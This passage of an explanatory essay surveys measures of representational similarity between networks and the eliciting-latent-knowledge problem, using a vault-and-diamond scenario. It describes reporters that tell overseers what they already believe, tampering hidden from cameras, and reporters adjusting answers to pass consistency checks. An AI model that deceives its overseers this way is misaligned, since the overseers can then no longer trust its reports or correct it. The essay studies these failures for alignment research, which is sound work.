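Researchers who compare networks often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) made popular. It starts from similarities rather than dissimilarities. Let X be a table with one row for each item, containing the numbers with which the first network represents it, and let Y be the same for the second network. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then give the similarity of every pair of items in each network. Centring adjusts K and L so that every row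 and column averages zero, which removes whatever all the items have in common. In the formula that *RL's Razor* (2025) gives, with K̄ and L̄ for the centred tables,

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²).

The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a network's representation or changing its overall scale makes no difference.

CKA gives most weight to the largest distinctions. Suppose the overseer represents each of the four events with two numbers, ±2 for whether anyone is in danger and ±1 for whether the event involves the fire alarm or the gas sensor. The AI uses ±1 for danger and ±2 for the instrument. Their CKA is 8/17, or 0.47. Now suppose both agents add a third number for the time of day, +4 for night and −4 for day, and that the fire and the sensor fault happened at night. CKA rises to 0.97, although the agents' numbers for danger and the instrument haven't changed.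 An overseer who saw a score of 0.97 would have to find out which distinctions produced it.

### Matching items without labels

Both of these measures assume that the researcher knows which item in one matrix corresponds to which item in the other. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment drops this assumption and looks for the pairing that makes the two matrices agree best. If D and D′ are the dissimilarity matrices, it minimises

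Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l. Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the method pairs item i in the first matrix with item k in the second. A pairing is good if items that are close together in one matrix go to items that are close together in the other. Afterwards, the researcher uses the labels to count how many items the method paired with themselves.

The best one-to-one pairing of the four events gets none right. It matches the overseer's fire with the AI's gas leak, her gas leak with its sensor fault, her sensor fault with its drill, and her drill with its fire. The squared differences over the six pairs of events total 6 for this pairing and 104 for the correct one.

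### People and language models on 93 colours

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) applied both kinds of comparison to colour. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so the study is more informative about the scores than about today's AI.

In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness rated pairs from a set of 93 colours on a scale of 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers gave each language model the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used in web design, and had it rate all 4,278 pairs five times. They averaged the ratings within each group of people and for each model. For comparison, they calculated colour differences with two standard formulas. One measures the distance between two colours' amounts of red, green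 and blue light (RGB), and the other uses a colour space designed to reflect human perception (LAB).

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours correctly matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

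Matching at random would get one colour in 93 right, or 1.1 per cent. GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than the LAB formula's, but the label-free method matched 85 colours for GPT-4 and four for the formula. Judged by correlation alone, the formula would seem to capture human colour similarity nearly as well as GPT-4 and better than GPT-3.5.

Correlations can hide such differences because most of the 4,278 pairs are easy to get roughly right. Any matrix that puts reds near oranges and far from blues will score well, even if it is wrong about which orange is closest to a particular red. Label-free matching, by contrast, works only if each colour's distances to the other 92 are distinctive enough to identify it. GPT-3.5's mistakes mostly matched a colour to a similar one, but the LAB formula's did not. A colour wheel is nearly symmetric, so a slightly distorted one may fit best when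 rotated, which puts almost every colour in the wrong place.

The matching rate can therefore exaggerate a difference as much as the correlation can hide it. The correlation uses only the order of the dissimilarities, but the matching uses their sizes after rescaling each matrix to run from 0 to 1. A formula that ordered every pair correctly could still match poorly if it made the large dissimilarities too large. GPT-4 had an advantage here because its instructions gave it the same 0–7 scale that people used. Converting all the matrices to ranks and matching them again would have been useful.

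Kawakita and colleagues add that they compared only GPT-4's ratings, so its internal representation of colour might differ from what the ratings suggest. When they showed patches of colour instead of colour codes to a version of GPT-4, its ratings matched people's slightly less well.

### Whether capable networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If human representations were part of this trend, an overseer could expect the mismatch between her ontology and those of AI systems to shrink as the systems improved.

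Huh and colleagues mainly measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item, they found the k items closest to it in each network's representation, then calculated the share that the two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. They then compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

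Several groups re-tested the claim in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because they are wider and deeper. Width is the number of dimensions in a representation. If two networks represent 1,024 items with pure, unrelated noise, their CKA will be about 0.5 when each has 1,024 dimensions and about 0.8 when each has 4,096. Depth raises scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances at a high one.

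To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

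Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. Linear CKA still showed some trend after calibration, though a much weaker one than in the raw scores.

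In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore designed a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items (a minimum spanning tree), then counted how many links the two networks shared. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap was above chance for every pair and generally grew with model size. Across these pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97.

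The new measure is less global than it sounds, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In a tree of 1,024 items, at least 512 of the 1,023 links connect an item to its nearest neighbour. Part of the high correlation therefore follows from how the tree is defined.

You and colleagues also reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two networks disagreed about its length. The scores kept about 85 per cent of their original value with a lenient penalty, 35 to 39 per cent with one ten times as strict, and about 6 per cent with one a hundred times as strict. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the networks' distances typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent, which is fairly close agreement for many purposes. But larger models lost their advantage over smaller ones as the penalty became stricter, so there is little sign that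 distances are converging with scale.

### How the number of items changes the answer

With only 1,024 items, two networks may agree on an item's neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest picture shows a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption is about the same make of car.

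The researchers increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. Between one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both lower figures are still far above chance. But two language models, or two vision models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of this size, so a large collection doesn't rule out agreement. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language held steady as the collection grew. The representations of vision and language models seem to match on broad categories but not on fine distinctions within them.

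The advantage of better language models also depended on the size of the collection. It was clear with 1,024 items but disappeared with a million when the researchers looked at only ten neighbours. Even with 1,024 items, the trend did not continue as Huh and colleagues had predicted. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and fitted a line to the models from the original study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average would have. On two older tests, which measure something closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

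Real pictures and captions can also each have many matches. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per picture or more pictures per caption, neighbour overlap fell. They treat this mainly as a fault in the measure, because overlap can fall either when models disagree or when they have different numbers of items available to them.

The choice of measure mattered as well. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on a standard collection of labelled photographs with long captions. Agreement between vision and language reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when they used CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when they used representational similarity analysis. This is because, as in the example with night and day, a few large dimensions dominated the CKA score. Three of them contributed about 80 per cent of it, and the models agreed well on those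 three. The rank correlation between the matrices was 0.75 with only these dimensions and 0.55 with all of them. Missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the gap, because captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement.

These results seem to weaken You and colleagues' case for wider convergence, since You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items as the earlier studies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that properties of the models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it is given. An overseer has particular reason to worry about fine distinctions, because two agents that agree about broad categories would both place a diamond in a vault close to a photograph of a diamond in a vault.

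### Translating between models without paired data

If two models arrange their representations alike, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages. They trained a network called vec2vec on a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by another. Training rewarded the network for producing vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, for recovering the original vector after translating it to the other model's space and back, and for preserving the similarities between passages.

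They then translated new passages and ranked 8,192 candidates by how close they were to each translation. The right candidate should come first.

| Passages | Translation | Right candidate first | Average rank of right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | Granite to GTR | 99% | 1.2 |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | GTR to E5 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Medical records | Granite to GTR | 60% | 23 |
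| Medical records | GTR to E5 | 1% | 1,414 |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | Granite to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text | 35% | 227 |
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | GTE to CLIP | 0% | 3,233 |

The results in the first two rows are remarkable. Newman's objection that structure alone settles almost nothing has less force here, because the relation is fixed in advance as similarity and there are few ways to rearrange a million passages that preserve their similarities. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings kept enough meaning for Jha and colleagues to extract information from as many as 80 per cent of a sample of company emails, using only the emails' embeddings.

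Such a translation can fail on the medical records, which contain technical terms that hardly appear in the training data. For translations between GTR and E5, the average similarity to the target was 0.83 on the Wikipedia passages and 0.82 on the medical records, but the share of correct matches fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent. An overseer who monitored only the average similarity would have missed this failure.

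Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler method. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models by comparing how similar each model's clusters are to one another. It uses the pairs to fit an approximate rotation from one space to the other, then refines that rotation. The method matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy and needed about 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. The pairing step uses the same idea as Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. Jha and colleagues had applied that alignment directly to individual passages, and it did little better than chance for models built on different base networks, even when they supplied the right candidates.

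All but one of these models learned from text alone, so Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. A person and an AI share neither, and nobody has a million internal representations from a person to train on.

### What capable agents must have learned

Almost all of this evidence concerns still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the effects of actions. But there is a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to have something in common. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment.

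Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each next state. A goal consists of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

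|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The calculation uses the agent's choices between two goals that can't both succeed. For example, suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a valve. One could ask the agent to press it 50 times and aim for either at most 20 openings or more than 20. An agent that chooses well will pick whichever is more likely. One can then vary the number 20, and the point where the agent switches goals shows roughly how often it expects the valve to open.

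If the valve opens half the time and the agent performs as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14. Relative to an event's probability, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If pressing the button has one chance in a thousand of causing an explosion, the limit is about 0.006, six times that probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat an explosion as impossible.

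Agents that plan only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act optimally even when the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as agents mastered longer goals.

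The theorem requires the researcher to choose the variables in advance. The researcher lists the states, defines the goals in terms of them, and gets back probabilities for moving between them. The result is a model in the researcher's variables, even if the agent's own world model S′ is organised quite differently. Both kinds of orbit network could pass such a test. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's behaviour contains certain information, but not that the agent and the researcher share an ontology.

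The recovered model also describes the real environment, not the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to what an overseer wants. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the same calculation recovers the probabilities it assigns. The overseer could then measure its beliefs without looking inside the network. But she would need an AI that pursued whatever goal she gave it, and the main theorem assumes that the agent can see the state, so it doesn't cover the case where a camera gives a false view of the diamond. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to estimate a model.

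Richens and Everitt (2024) proved earlier that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. This is a stronger conclusion, because an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, it may know that a valve's temperature and pressure will both rise after it presses a button, but not whether the temperature raises the pressure or the pressure raises the temperature. It would need to know this if someone started cooling the valve. This theorem also takes the list of variables as given.

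### Identical matrices and opposite beliefs

Two agents' representations can match perfectly even if the agents believe different things. Suppose the overseer and the AI each assign a probability that each of four valves is open, and treat two valves as similar if their probabilities are close.

| | Valve A | Valve B | Valve C | Valve D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's probability that it is open | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
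| AI's probability that it is open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both agents put valves A and B 0.1 apart, A and C 0.5 apart, and A and D 0.8 apart, and their other distances also match. Representational similarity analysis gives a correlation of 1, CKA is 1, and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment pairs every valve with itself with zero distortion. Yet the agents disagree about whether each valve is more likely open or shut, and the KL divergence between their beliefs about valve A is 2.54 bits. All three measures miss this because they depend only on the relations between valves, which stay the same when each valve's probabilities of being open and shut are swapped.

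Oktar and colleagues discuss a similar case in which two people, Sarah and Casey, experience individual colours differently but largely agree on which colours are alike. What looks red to one may look green to the other. Oktar and colleagues regard this difference as harmless for communication, and for colours it is, because Sarah and Casey can point at the same tomato and agree to call it red. The two agents at the plant may also use the word "open" in the same way but would still send an engineer to different valves.

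In most studies the items are words or pictures, and the matrices describe how an agent arranges the possible states. They don't contain probabilities, so they leave out how likely the agent thinks each state is, which its beliefs depend on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation is about. A network's response to diamonds might equally represent "a diamond or a good photograph of one", and two networks that shared this confusion would match well.

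A high score is still useful if it survives calibration, a large collection of items and a test of fine distinctions. It suggests that a simple translation between the two agents may exist, and the overseer could start looking for one. To learn what the AI believes about valve A, she would still have to ask it or find the belief inside the network.

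## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a system to report in human terms

The most direct way to learn what an AI believes about a valve or a diamond is to train it to answer questions. But people can reward only the answers they think are right, so the AI may learn to tell them what they already think. Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They limited it to plain questions about things people already understand, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and asked how to get an honest answer when the AI knows it and the people watching the camera don't.

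### The vault and the reporter

In their story, an AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery that no person could operate. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever sequence leads to a video they like. Most of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that traps a burglar and one that lets him leave a photograph in front of the camera could lead to videos that look equally good.

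The predictor must somehow account for the photograph, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to see, and hope it will also answer honestly about plans they can't follow.

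To see how this could fail, suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which. Each node has a rule for its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it. Real predictors and people are messier, but if a training method fails even for a predictor this simple, there is little reason to trust it with a messier one.

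The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond, then sets the human's node to the value that covers the position where it found it.

The human simulator takes the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. It does not use the position nodes.

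| What the predictor has worked out | Camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
| Diamond stolen, photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | Stolen | In the vault |
| Diamond stolen, no photograph | Empty vault | Stolen | Stolen |

The reporters disagree only in the middle row, and people can't label such cases correctly because the photograph fools them. If the training data leave these cases out, both reporters get a perfect score. If the data include a mislabeled one, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

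How a direct translator should handle a concept from a mistaken theory is less clear. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the overseers use the word for whatever makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that miasma was absent. They would not reject a training method for getting such a case wrong, since the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to settle the answer.

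### The intended map and the indirect map

The direct translator applies the intended map c from the AI's states to the human's. The human simulator uses an indirect map, which runs through the predicted observation:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

For each AI state s′, c* takes the observation O′(s′) that s′ would produce and uses the human's world model to infer which human state could have produced it. Several human states may fit, so c* gives a probability distribution over them.

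In the earlier example, the overseer and the AI expected the same video but disagreed about the diamond. The AI gave 0.10 to the diamond being in place, 0.80 to a theft hidden by a photograph and 0.10 to an open theft. The camera shows a diamond in the first two cases, so c* translates each as a probability of 0.99 that the diamond is in the vault. The AI's translated belief is then 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 for the same three cases, which is exactly what the overseer believes. The indirect map therefore hides all of their disagreement, which the intended map would have revealed.

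The indirect map always divides probability among the states that fit a given observation in the same proportions as the human's own model. The translated belief can therefore differ from the human's only in the probability it assigns to each observation, and the KL divergence between them equals the predictive divergence. If an overseer unknowingly trains a human simulator and then compares its answers with her own opinions, she learns only whether she and the AI expect the same video.

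Christiano and colleagues argue that de Blanc's method for matching two models can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything will look normal from now on. Mapping this state to the human model's normal state reproduces that model's predictions perfectly, so a search for maps that preserve predictions may well select it.

### Why the indirect map may be easier to learn

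A reporter that uses the indirect map has to represent the human's prior P and observation rule O, but not the video, which the predictor already supplies. To use the intended map, it has to represent c, which may be long and complicated if the two ontologies differ a lot. Training that favours simple solutions could then favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which three simple rules determine each step. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only counts of live cells, and have learned from these to recognise objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for every object, so its dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator needs only the people's rules of thumb about how objects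 behave, which should grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler. It may also be faster, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

Christiano was not very confident in the argument from simplicity when he first made it. He didn't think human thought works like a tidy world model, and he saw that the intended map might add less complexity than it seems to. Someone who has the AI's world model and c can work out most of the human's world model, so if a system has to represent human beliefs anyway, learning c might save as much complexity as it adds. He concluded that the problem was probably real, but that someone should work through more examples to check.

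### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a two-player game. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. Even one unlikely world is enough to defeat the method, so the counterexamples show that a method could fail but don't show how often it would.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and she exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and lose points, while the direct translator will get it right.

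The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human terms but more thoroughly than any person, checking all one hundred weaknesses. It correctly answers every training case that the direct translator does. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will report that nothing is wrong.

The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people about transistors and whatever else the predictor has learned. The breaker objects that this may be too expensive. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may cost much less than training a system to explain why they fold that way. If the explanations cost more than the original AI, developers under competitive pressure won't pay for them. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed human the developers can afford, and miss whatever that human still doesn't know.

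Imitative generalisation tries to let people adopt the best predictive model that machine learning can find, instead of relying on explanations. It searches for the change to a person's world model that would most improve her predictions. In the worst case, however, the best model has no node for diamonds or robbers, so the builder still faces ontology mismatch even with better data. Christiano and his co-authors compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who run it. We could use the code to predict every video perfectly, but we would still have to find the diamond in it. They think people might well recognise the right correspondence once they saw it, but a training method needs a rule for recognising it, and nobody has one.

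### Penalties on bad reporters

If two reporters answer every training question equally well, the builder can add a training penalty for some feature of the reporter's computation, hoping that the human simulator has more of it than the direct translator. A penalty on complexity works only if the simulator is the more complex of the two. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed, while the translator grows with the predictor's ontology, as in the Game of Life. If the predictor is big enough, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty favors the simulator.

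A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only has to look it up, whereas the simulator must work it out again from the video. This advantage disappears if human reasoning about the training cases is fairly easy. The simulator's work then has a fixed limit, but a translator for a predictor with ten trillion nodes may have to read many of them to answer one question. Harder training cases would help only if they were hard for the simulator and not for the translator. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

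The simulator also depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. One could penalise reporters for using late results, which would favour a reporter that reads off the theft when the predictor first works it out. But suppose a burglar tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once he has done so, a reporter can work out that no human will ever believe in a theft, though it can't yet work out whether there will be one. The penalty then rewards a reporter that stops as soon as it has worked out either the truth or what the human will believe, because that reporter answers "not stolen" and finishes early.

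Another idea is to stop the reporter from using the predictor's model of humans. A predictor trained on videos of people has probably learned a lot about what they think, and a reporter could use this knowledge to become a human simulator easily. Preventing this doesn't solve the problem, because the reporter could learn its own model of human reasoning, and this might still be simpler than translating.

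The builder could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because a direct translator works with only one, while the human simulator works with any that produces videos. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be if every atom obeys the same laws.

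The last penalty is for answers that don't fit together across cases. Suppose that a pattern of memory access leads to undetectable tampering 49 per cent of the time and that the vault defeats the burglar 1 per cent of the time. The predictor assigns these probabilities, but people think that tampering and a successful defence each have a probability of 1 per cent. The predicted video shows a diamond about half the time. A human who sees the diamond thinks that the two explanations are about equally likely and that both are very unlikely to be true at once. Over many cases, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about a quarter of the time and a safe diamond about a quarter of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator's answers would not show this negative correlation.

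A human could notice this even if each answer looked reasonable on its own. She might also notice that, across two nearly identical break-ins, the reporter mentions tampering only when the tape is visible at the edge of the picture. Still, a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until they passed these checks. It would need to know where human expectations go wrong, but a model only slightly better than the human's might be enough. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample far from conclusive, and hope that some consistency check will make honesty the easiest way to pass.

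In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. For use in the meantime, he and his co-authors suggested training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. Even one such report matters, because a reporter that simulates a human is unlikely to report tampering that no human would suspect. The method still fails if all the reporters are simulators.

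### The impossibility theorems of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about training by feedback. It represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. The agent may face many conditions, such as an ordinary day or one when the wind gauge has jammed. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each.

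Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest answer gives the value that the agent considers most probable, while a truthful answer gives the actual value. A football referee who repeats a reliable linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. They show that the two usually coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding truthful answers would then reward honesty too, but an evaluator has to give the reward, and she can only reward answers that match her own best guess.

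The first theorem is that every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If a teacher marks a random tenth of answers wrongly, her mistakes are not learnable, and her pupils can do no better than give the right answer. But if she always accepts 54 as the product of 7 and 8 and rejects 56, a pupil who has noticed this and wants full marks will write 54.

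This result follows almost directly from rewarding the agent for matching the evaluator, and it depends on the agent being perfectly optimal. If the evaluator makes one learnable mistake in a million answers, an honest agent loses almost no reward, and real training might well produce such an agent. Christiano and colleagues had already proposed ways to reduce such mistakes, such as penalising an answer only if a human is confident that an alternative is better, and training an AI critic to point out where the human may be wrong.

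The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all in training, but would make some under conditions that training leaves out. The proof can be put in five steps:

1. Consider two goals. One is to give the answer that is most probably true, and the other is to give the answer the evaluator will approve.
2. Under every training condition, the best answers for both goals are the same, because the evaluator is always right.
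3. An agent with either goal is therefore robustly capable in training.
4. Under some other condition the evaluator is wrong, and there the two agents give different answers.
5. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may therefore produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

For example, a programmer might label code as correct or incorrect and never make a mistake. An agent trained on her labels could learn to recognise correct code, or to recognise code she would call correct. These would give different answers only for code with a flaw too subtle for her to find.

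Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, the strategy might produce either agent. This definition already contains much of the conclusion, and the theorem gives no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. "Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for the result. The theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome for developers who have no reason to expect one capable agent rather than the other.

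### What the theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues deliberately set ontology mismatch aside. Their most important assumption is that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and they also assume that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In their setting, the agent has its own node for the diamond's location, so there are no position nodes to translate, but it may still report what the evaluator thinks instead of what it believes itself.

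The negative results also apply when the variables don't match, because a training strategy that guaranteed honesty in general would have to guarantee it when they do match. The definition of honesty is harder to extend. If a question concerns a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's world model, the agent has no most probable value to report. A theory of honesty for such an agent would first need a definition of correct translation.

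The agent must also be right about everything it directly observes. The first theorem and the result connecting honesty with truth further require that the best answers change when the world changes, and that an answer affects only the reward. The second theorem's proof does not use this last condition, which is hard to meet in the vault, where the answers help determine which plan the AI carries out.

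The definition of honesty in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't require an AI to report how confident it is, which an overseer needs to know to compare its beliefs with hers. Suppose she thinks a valve is open with a probability of 0.99, and the AI gives it 0.51. If she asks whether the valve is open, an honest AI will say yes, and she will think they agree, even though the divergence of its belief from hers is 2.26 bits. To see the difference, she would have to train it to report probabilities, and the usual scoring rules for rewarding honest probabilities require someone to find out what actually happened.

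### Which strategies escape

The second theorem does not apply to a strategy that gives the developers a reason to expect an honest agent rather than an equally capable simulator. The 2021 penalties all attempt to provide such a reason by favouring some reporters over others based on how they compute their answers. The theorem does not show that these penalties fail, and the counterexamples to them are separate arguments. Reading beliefs from a network's internal activations, for example with probes, also uses information beyond the agent's behaviour.

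Ordinary training might also produce an honest reporter. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, so even if designers add no penalty, training may favor direct translation if it happens to be simpler than simulating a human. The Game of Life example shows why designers can't count on it being simpler.

Developers could also try to make the evaluator right under every condition the agent will meet, so that the two goals never diverge. More cameras and better-informed evaluators bring them closer to this, but an AI that searches for plans that look good on video will also find plans that fool the new cameras.

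### Later attempts

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried giving the model a description of its evaluator's weaknesses with each training example. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope that the model will answer as if that evaluator were judging it.

In one test, a small language model had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as right or wrong. The reward for accepting a wrong answer varied, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. With labels for a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. That average covers nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

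The test is also easier than the vault case. In part of the training range, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it, so the model had practice at being honest when honesty was rewarded. In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels for the slant, then asked for unbiased ones. It scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 per cent without labels. It had scored 82.0 per cent before the slanted training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the loss.

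It is unclear how a model would interpret "an ideal evaluator" if its evaluators had all missed the photograph. It might take the phrase to mean someone who knows where the diamond is, or equally an unusually careful human watching the video. The second possibility is the one the breaker raised in reply to the first data proposal.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a step before training that separates what is true from what people say. From a guard's report, their system would learn "the guard said that the diamond is in the vault" rather than "the diamond is in the vault". It would treat whether the diamond is there as a latent variable that might explain why he said it. Developers could then ask about the diamond itself, using the wording reserved for facts, instead of asking what a guard would say.

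This could make training favor the direct translator, because one fact about the diamond can explain the guard's report, the camera image and the weight on the pedestal. But when people are fooled, "people believe that the diamond is there" explains their reports better than the truth does, so the variable that the system labels as a fact could come to represent the belief. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will usually favor factual explanations, and say that experiments would have to confirm this. They set out what separating facts from reports must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it.

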